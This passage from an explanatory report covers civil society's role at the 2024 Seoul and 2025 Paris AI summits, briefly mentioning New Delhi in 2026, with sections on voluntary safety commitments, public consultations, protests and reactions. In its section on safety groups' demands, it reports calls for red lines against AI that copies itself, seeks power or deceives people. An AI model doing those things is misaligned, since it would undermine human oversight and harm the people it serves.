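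The leaders also signed a statement of intent on cooperation between their AI safety institutes. They wanted the institutes to use compatible methods and, where appropriate, to share information about models and monitor harms. They did not set out a role for civil society in this network.

### Reactions from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and the Future of Life Institute

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* has the fullest set of reactions. Matt Davies, who led UK public policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, thought the agreements set a useful direction but said that Seoul had "not necessarily" fixed the lack of trade unions and civil society at Bletchley Park. His institute was itself one of the few groups invited to both summits.

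Davies was also concerned that civil society still had little contact with the leaders of the new safety institutes and little presence on their boards, where it could have helped to set priorities. He wanted the institutes to work with regulators and to study how AI systems behave in society, as well as testing models in isolation.

Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who helped coordinate the 2023 open letter, thought that company influence began long before a summit. He said that technology firms fund academic research on AI and control the computing power it needs, so they largely determine what academics study and what future experts learn. The safety institutes then hire from this narrow pool. He called the result an "insidious and pervasive" form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over those meant to oversee it.

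This would be a problem even at a summit with few companies, because officials and academics could share the industry's assumptions without representing it. Cantwell-Corn gave no figures for the effect, and not all academics side with the industry. On the same day as the Korean statement, 25 leading researchers called in the journal *Science* for strict regulation of AI companies. Cantwell-Corn proposed that governments pay for independent expertise and involve workers and affected communities in deciding whether to introduce AI. Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute at the summit, largely agreed. She thought many talented people would gladly work in the public interest if independent funding existed.

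Cantwell-Corn was more positive about the range of risks discussed, and saw the greater attention to known harms as the summit's main success. The official programme supports this view, as the UK government listed labour-market effects, misinformation, bias and energy use as subjects for the ministers' second session, whereas Bletchley Park had no session on employment. Cantwell-Corn also welcomed an £8.5 million British fund for research into "systemic" risks, which he hoped would cover work, public services and market concentration.

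Bello wanted governments to take every risk seriously, "whether speculative or already occurring", as Computer Weekly paraphrased her. She valued the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda, and one of the few where the United States and China discussed it together. She called the cooperation between safety institutes "a very practical outcome" and said the next step was to appoint a coordinator. She also noted that the participating governments had unanimously welcomed Yoshua Bengio's interim scientific report.

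However, according to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, and China signed neither the Declaration nor the ministerial statement. Bello's case for the forum therefore depends more on the value of discussion than on agreements between the two powers.

Her colleague Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, was less satisfied. The institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* reports that he accused large technology companies, in comments to The Guardian, of drawing attention away from existential risk to delay regulation. He compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's. At the time of Bletchley Park, Abeba Birhane had made the opposite charge about talk of human extinction. Both accusations could be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times, since a company that opposes a law can benefit from any subject that delays it.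 Tegmark also called for action on ongoing harms, so he and Cantwell-Corn differed mainly in emphasis.

### The companies' commitments and the comparison with medicines

Rights groups and safety groups came closest to a common position on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed on the first day. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Computer Weekly set out what they promised to do:

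1. Assess the risks of their models at every stage, from development to use.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be unacceptable.
3. Explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Refrain from developing or deploying a system if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently.
5. Publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit.

Companies also agreed to explain how they involved governments, civil society and the public in assessing risk. But they could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justified. They would still share more detail with governments and other "trusted actors". The companies wrote their own thresholds, judged whether they had crossed them and had considerable freedom over what to publish.

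There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley Park to early testing had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments a historic first, but gave no date for legislation.

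Davies and Bello both compared AI with medicines. Davies said that governments had set a high bar for putting a drug on the market and given regulators the power to decide whether a company's evidence met it. Drug companies contribute to testing but cannot set its terms, and a regulator can take a product off the market. Bello said that nobody would ask pharmaceutical laboratories to write their own rules and then make those rules voluntary. She regarded AI models as experimental objects and wanted independent bodies to test them before they reached the market.

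Davies thought the order of events mattered as much as the final rules. If governments accepted the voluntary commitments first and added enforcement later, he argued, industry would by then have largely written the standards, and governments would have little power to change them. Under a voluntary system, he said, companies "can simply decide to walk away". Before governments negotiated any further, he wanted regulators to have the legal power to refuse market approval. Cantwell-Corn called self-regulation a "classic play" by powerful industries to avoid effective rules. He thought rivalry between states made the problem worse, because governments feared they would lose their technological lead if they regulated.

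The comparison is strong on who should decide but weaker on what a regulator should test. A drug company seeks approval for particular uses and runs trials to show that the drug works and is safe enough for them. A general-purpose AI model has countless uses, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had itself just questioned how much model evaluations could reveal. Evaluators told its researchers that existing practices suited companies better than regulators or the public. Even with the legal power to refuse approval, a regulator would need better tests to know when to use it.

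As a partial answer, the 25 researchers writing in *Science*, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, proposed that developers make a "safety case", a structured argument that a system cannot cause harm, as companies do in aviation. This would leave the burden of proof with the developer even where no standard test exists. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reports that they also argued for more money by comparing the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

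Not every critic wanted immediate legislation. Jamie Moles, a manager at the cyber security firm ExtraHop, was unimpressed by the commitments and pointed out that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term risks. But he did not trust politicians to regulate problems they did not fully understand, and preferred that company leaders publicly state what they would do. Bengio called the commitments an important step but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

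### The AI Global Forum and the protests elsewhere

The Korean government held its own AI Global Forum on 22 May, at the same site as the ministers' meeting and with mostly the same participants. In his *Opening Remarks*, the foreign minister, Cho (2024), called it a "multi-stakeholder platform" for an inclusive dialogue. A month earlier, Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month* had reported a narrower plan, in which the government would invite senior officials and leading figures from industry and academia.

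Companies were prominent at the opening. Fourteen of them, including Naver, Samsung, Google and OpenAI, made a Seoul business pledge to cooperate with safety institutes and to label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. According to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*, the keynote speakers were Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who urged governments to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and Marc Raibert, founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics.

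The first expert session, chaired by a university president, was about guaranteeing digital rights, the main concern of at least two of the six groups that had complained about their exclusion. The speakers named in Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* came from the Korean and Polish governments, the Korean software industry's trade association, Amazon Web Services and Naver. That list may be incomplete, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* (2024) mentions unnamed civil society figures among those who discussed the business pledge. Even so, there is little sign that the forum included the critical Korean NGOs that the summit had left out.

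There seems to have been no independent side event in Seoul comparable to the AI Fringe, and no protest at the summit itself. The main demonstrations took place a week earlier, on 13 May, when PauseAI supporters gathered in 13 countries, including Britain, the United States, Brazil and Germany. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models until developers allow thorough safety tests. Its spokesperson Liron Shapira told KQED, in *As OpenAI unveils big update, protesters call for pause*, that the group hoped regulators in Seoul would establish that companies had no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own.

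The protests were small. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted about 20 people outside the technology department in London. They were worried mainly about the dangers of future models, but also about present harms. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, condemned AI companies for their treatment of workers and for taking other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said that demand for freelance work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT was released, though she was protesting mainly because she feared what later systems might do.

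## Paris, 2025: wide consultation, disputed access and a divided response

France consulted thousands of people before the Paris summit, compared with the hundreds the United Kingdom consulted before Bletchley Park. The French government put an envoy in charge of each of the summit's five themes and counted more than 700 stakeholders in the five working groups. It said it had also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, but did not give separate figures for the two groups.

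The numbers are clearer for the working group on AI governance. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired it, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months and had 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Civil society had more members than industry, but the group's job was to find points of agreement and map what AI governance needed, and the result was a statement by its two chairs.

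### What citizens and experts asked for

According to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, five organisations ran the main consultation: The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; the online consultation platform Make.org; the French Digital Council; and institutes at the École normale supérieure and Sciences Po.

Citizens could take part online from 16 September to 4 November 2024. The organisers asked them one question, which became the title of the results, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes for, against or neutral. Analysts accepted 502 of the proposals and grouped similar ones. They treated an idea as popular if more than 60 per cent of votes were in favour, and as controversial if support was lower and more than 15 per cent were against. After removing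 borderline cases, they were left with 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

Among the popular ideas, monitoring the spread of AI and keeping it under human control had the most proposals (34). Another 27 proposals would have limited AI to particular uses, and 20 called for common ethical rules and global governance. Participants were divided over using AI in schools or to guide public policy, and disagreed about 14 proposals to stop using AI altogether. Participants selected themselves, unlike the members of the 2023 People's Panel, so people with strong views on AI may be over-represented.

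The Future Society also consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. It drew five priorities from the two consultations. The table compares them with the Paris Statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full.

| Subject | What the consultation asked for | What governments put in the Statement |
|---|---|---|
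| Global governance | Scientific cooperation on AI risks; ways for civil society and the Global South to take part | Support for a UN scientific panel and global dialogue; "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues", with no procedure |
| Safety | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | A note of the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |
| Education and work | A global education initiative; a task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
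| Environment | A public ranking of AI's environmental performance; mandatory efficiency standards | An observatory on AI's energy use |
| Public interest | AI for health, climate action and countering disinformation | A platform and incubator for public interest AI |

Governments took up most of the subjects but left out the measures that would have bound companies or let outsiders check their promises. Nick Moës, The Future Society's executive director, judged a draft of the text similarly. He told Transformer's *Leaked* that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and matched his organisation's recommendation, but he wanted stronger international action against systemic risks and harms to particular groups.

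### The letter on global AI governance

Renaissance Numérique and its allies thought that consultation was not enough. In an open letter before the summit, they praised the public exercise but complained that governments usually heard civil society only after taking their decisions, in a "performative and tick-the-box manner". They wanted a permanent seat at the table. The text, in Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, has three demands:

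1. Open selection: authorities should publish how they choose civil society members for expert groups, including those that write technical standards, and should look beyond the best-established organisations.
2. A duty to respond: bodies that ask civil society for contributions should report on what they did with them.
3. Funding: dedicated money should help organisations with few resources to take part.

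The duty to respond would have been easy for hosts to meet and for others to check. But the signatories softened it in the detail by asking summit participants only to "encourage" such mechanisms. The French organisers sent the citizens' ideas to the working groups, but governments did not mention the consultation in the Statement or explain which ideas they had rejected. Funding is a harder problem because groups that depend on government money may find it difficult to criticise governments. The signatories warned of "instrumentalisation" but did not explain how to avoid it when groups receive public money.

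Data Privacy Brasil announced the letter as the work of more than 40 organisations. It has 43 named signatories, but about a third are academics and two organisations appear twice, which leaves roughly 25 organisations. They included groups that disagreed about which risks mattered most but agreed on how governments should treat them. Among the signatories were AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated systems, and the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative. Maxime Fournes signed for PauseIA, the French counterpart of PauseAI. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, who had complained about the closed doors at Bletchley Park, also signed.

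### Who could get in, and who wrote the text

Access Now and some of its partners, particularly those from the EU, attended the main summit. Access Now regretted that the organisers had invited only a few civil society groups, especially from the global majority, and had given technology companies the most prominent places. TEDIC found the panels on human rights few, shallow and dominated by large companies. *AI Summit* (2025), by the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, lists the cost of taking part and "opaque invitation processes" as lasting obstacles for civil society.

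Konstantinos Komaitis went further in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), an analysis for DFRLab, an American research group that studies the online world. He wrote that any civil society organisation would have found it extremely difficult to get a ticket, that governments met behind closed doors on the second day, and that they alone had written the Statement. TEDIC also reported criticism that the drafters had not consulted civil society or academics.

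The leaked draft supports part of this complaint. It is dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened, and is almost word for word the text that governments signed. It already described, in the past tense, a discussion of AI and energy at the summit "in a multi-stakeholder format". Campaigners at the Grand Palais therefore had practically no chance of changing the wording. However, the draft does not show who influenced it earlier, and the ten organisations in the governance working group had had seven months to make their case to officials.

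Other participants were more satisfied. Linda Griffin of Mozilla told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that France "did a good job of broadening the tent". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped that Paris had set "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society participation. Both organisations had been on the Bletchley Park list, so they could compare the two summits directly, but both were established groups that hosts already knew.

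Opinions also differed on how well the summit included global majority countries. Faisal Lalani, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, thought it had made a point of including them, although he wanted future declarations to contain more commitments initiated by them (quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025)). He was mostly describing governments, while Access Now and TEDIC were counting NGOs. South Africa, Brazil and Nigeria could all sign the Statement even if no campaign group from those countries attended.

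### Side events, a counter-summit and protests

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports around 100 side events over about ten days, some organised by the French government and others independently. Companies and investors showed off products and looked for business, while other participants seemed to CSIS to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

The civil society side event of 11 February took place at a law firm's offices. Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance* (2025) sets out a three-hour programme that began with the results of the consultation, followed by four short talks. Sarah Andrew of the campaign group Avaaz was to speak on evidence of harm to human rights, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI on how well large companies manage risk, Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project on African civil society, and Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique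 on the subject of the letter, how to include civil society properly.

The hosts reserved the longest session, just over an hour, for everyone present to write a "wish list" for future summits. They planned to ask what had kept civil society out of earlier discussions and whether France had involved it meaningfully before and during the summit. Renaissance Numérique had prepared for this with three meetings in Geneva, Brussels and Paris in 2024, which drew on more than 60 experts.

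Griffin told Computer Weekly that the fringe events had allowed "freer conversations", in which people could express their anger at how few companies dominated the AI market. She said she had not heard such direct criticism at any other large AI gathering.

AI safety groups had their own programme. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February and ended it with a ten-point call to action, according to *Meet PERCEY*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter. Besides future catastrophes, the conference covered AI's environmental costs. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* describes a talk by the researcher Kate Crawford, who warned that more efficient models could increase total energy use because people would use them more. During the summit week, Yoshua Bengio spoke at many side events about his international report on AI safety, whose first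 full edition had just come out.

Some critics did not want to take part in the official programme. On the afternoon of 10 February, the philosopher Éric Sadin and the French journalists' union SNJ held a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres from the Grand Palais. The Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices, a group of artists' and writers' unions, backed the meeting in *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) as a chance for people to testify about AI's effects on their lives and work. Le Quotidien de l'Art reported that the counter-summit ran for two days.

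Hiatus, a coalition of French organisations, had launched three days earlier. Its manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025), accused governments of subordinating public policy to the technology industry and rejected the idea that AI's spread was inevitable. PauseAI called protests in Paris, New York and other cities between 7 and 11 February. Its *Next International Protest* asked supporters to press delegates to make safety the summit's main subject. Hiatus had a broader target than PauseAI, as it opposed the mass deployment of any kind of AI.

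### Reactions to the Paris Statement

Rights groups had wanted binding rules. On the eve of the summit, in Amnesty International's *Global/France* (2025), Damini Satija urged governments to make progress on regulation and not to be "swayed by corporate interests". The Statement used much of these groups' language, including references to human rights, gender equality and market concentration, but contained no enforceable obligations.

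Access Now thought the signatories had "the right intentions" but had produced a text "devoid of tangible action". It pointed out that the UN General Assembly had already gone further by calling for a ban on AI systems that could not comply with human rights law. ARTICLE 19 called the human rights wording weak and generic. It also complained that the summit focused on companies' use of AI and neglected its use in welfare, migration and policing, where some of the most serious abuses occur.

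Davies (2025) gathered further reactions for Euronews in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. Galissaire doubted that the signatories shared a definition of "sustainable" or "inclusive", and said they had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. Like Moës, she was more hopeful about the energy observatory.

Many of the rights groups' objections concerned the speeches and investment announcements. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. EDRi accused the French government of putting business needs above the public interest, with encouragement from the Commission's "de-regulation agenda". Shortly afterwards the EU dropped a proposed directive intended to help people harmed by AI seek redress, which gave the complaint more weight.

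The environment was one of the summit's official priorities. EDRi, TEDIC and more than 100 other organisations demanded that the AI industry phase out fossil fuels, keep computing within environmental limits and give the public a say over new infrastructure. The summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI, by contrast, had no binding obligations. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp explained that AlgorithmWatch, which they lead, did not take part in "window-dressing activities".

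AI safety groups made different demands. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) called for red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. It also called for independent checks on leading companies' systems. The Statement included neither measure. Governments also ignored the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose before Paris, and did no more than "note" the companies' safety commitments. According to CSIS, many of the companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented theirs at the summit.

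Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Stuart Russell called the failure to deal with catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, by contrast, welcomed the move away from speculative dangers and treated the American and British refusals to sign as a missed chance to make it permanent. Rights groups and safety groups could both call the Statement empty, but they would have added different things to it.

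They also disagreed about who should attend. The Future of Life Institute asked France to balance companies, officials, academics and civil society. But for later summits it suggested one track on general-purpose AI, mainly for the countries with the strongest AI capabilities and their major companies, and another on wider public interest opportunities. The general-purpose AI track might have made agreement on severe risks easier, but it would also have resembled the second day at Bletchley Park, when Amba Kak found few civil society representatives present.

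### The refusals to sign

A British government spokesperson said that the Statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The United States gave no detailed explanation, but CSIS reported that the US government disliked the Statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-president JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

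The British explanation overlapped with the safety groups' criticism, and some people on the safety side approved of the refusals to sign. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider not signing if the United States declined. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI risk, who thought the United States should not sign a text that avoided the main safety issues.

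CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. In a statement to Davies, Max Tegmark blamed the refusals on the text's weakness. But in its newsletter afterwards, the institute described the American and British refusal as "another miss" for international cooperation. The institute could, without contradiction, advise against signing a weak text and regret that governments failed to agree on a better one, but the newsletter did not repeat the advice.

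Rights and transparency groups in Britain were more critical of their government. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the decision not to sign damaged the country's standing on trustworthy AI. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether ministers objected to anything specific or wanted to stay "on the good side of Trump and US investors".

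Reports differ on how many did sign because some writers counted only countries while others included the European Union and the African Union Commission, and because the list seems to have grown. The Prime Minister of Canada published 60 names, comprising 58 countries and the two regional bodies, and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gave 58 countries. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* referred to 60 signatories "so far". Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later counted 63, comprising 61 countries and the same two bodies. Computer Weekly also reported 61 countries, but CSIS used that number for countries and regional blocs together, probably by mistake or from an intermediate list.

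### Current AI and the summit in New Delhi

The summit's most popular result among civil society groups was Current AI, a foundation that Macron launched to fund AI in the public interest. It plans to widen access to good datasets, pay for open source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. Computer Weekly lists ten countries among the foundation's backers, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, along with philanthropies and companies such as Google and Salesforce.

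Access Now welcomed the foundation's promise to listen to civil society and asked it to fund digital rights movements as well. Such funding would have partly met the open letter's third demand, since money for datasets and software does not pay for an NGO to scrutinise governments or travel to a summit. Müller and Spielkamp were also encouraged that some of the summit's money was going to AI that served society.

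Their main worry was independence. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that the funders would probably pull Current AI in different directions, and that much would therefore depend on who sat on its board. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute warned that even "public AI" might run on private companies' cloud services, under contracts that left it unclear who owned public data. Abeba Birhane made the more basic objection that many public interest projects simply gave people more AI, on the assumption that technology could solve social problems.

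Griffin hoped that India, as the next host, would "double down" on inclusion. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in a developing country, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that tens of thousands of people attended. It also reported that experts criticised the declaration for offering voluntary initiatives instead of concrete pledges, so the demand for binding rules again went unmet. It is less clear whether civil society had more influence there, because a host can admit many people without explaining how it chose the speakers, responding to proposals or paying for small NGOs to attend.
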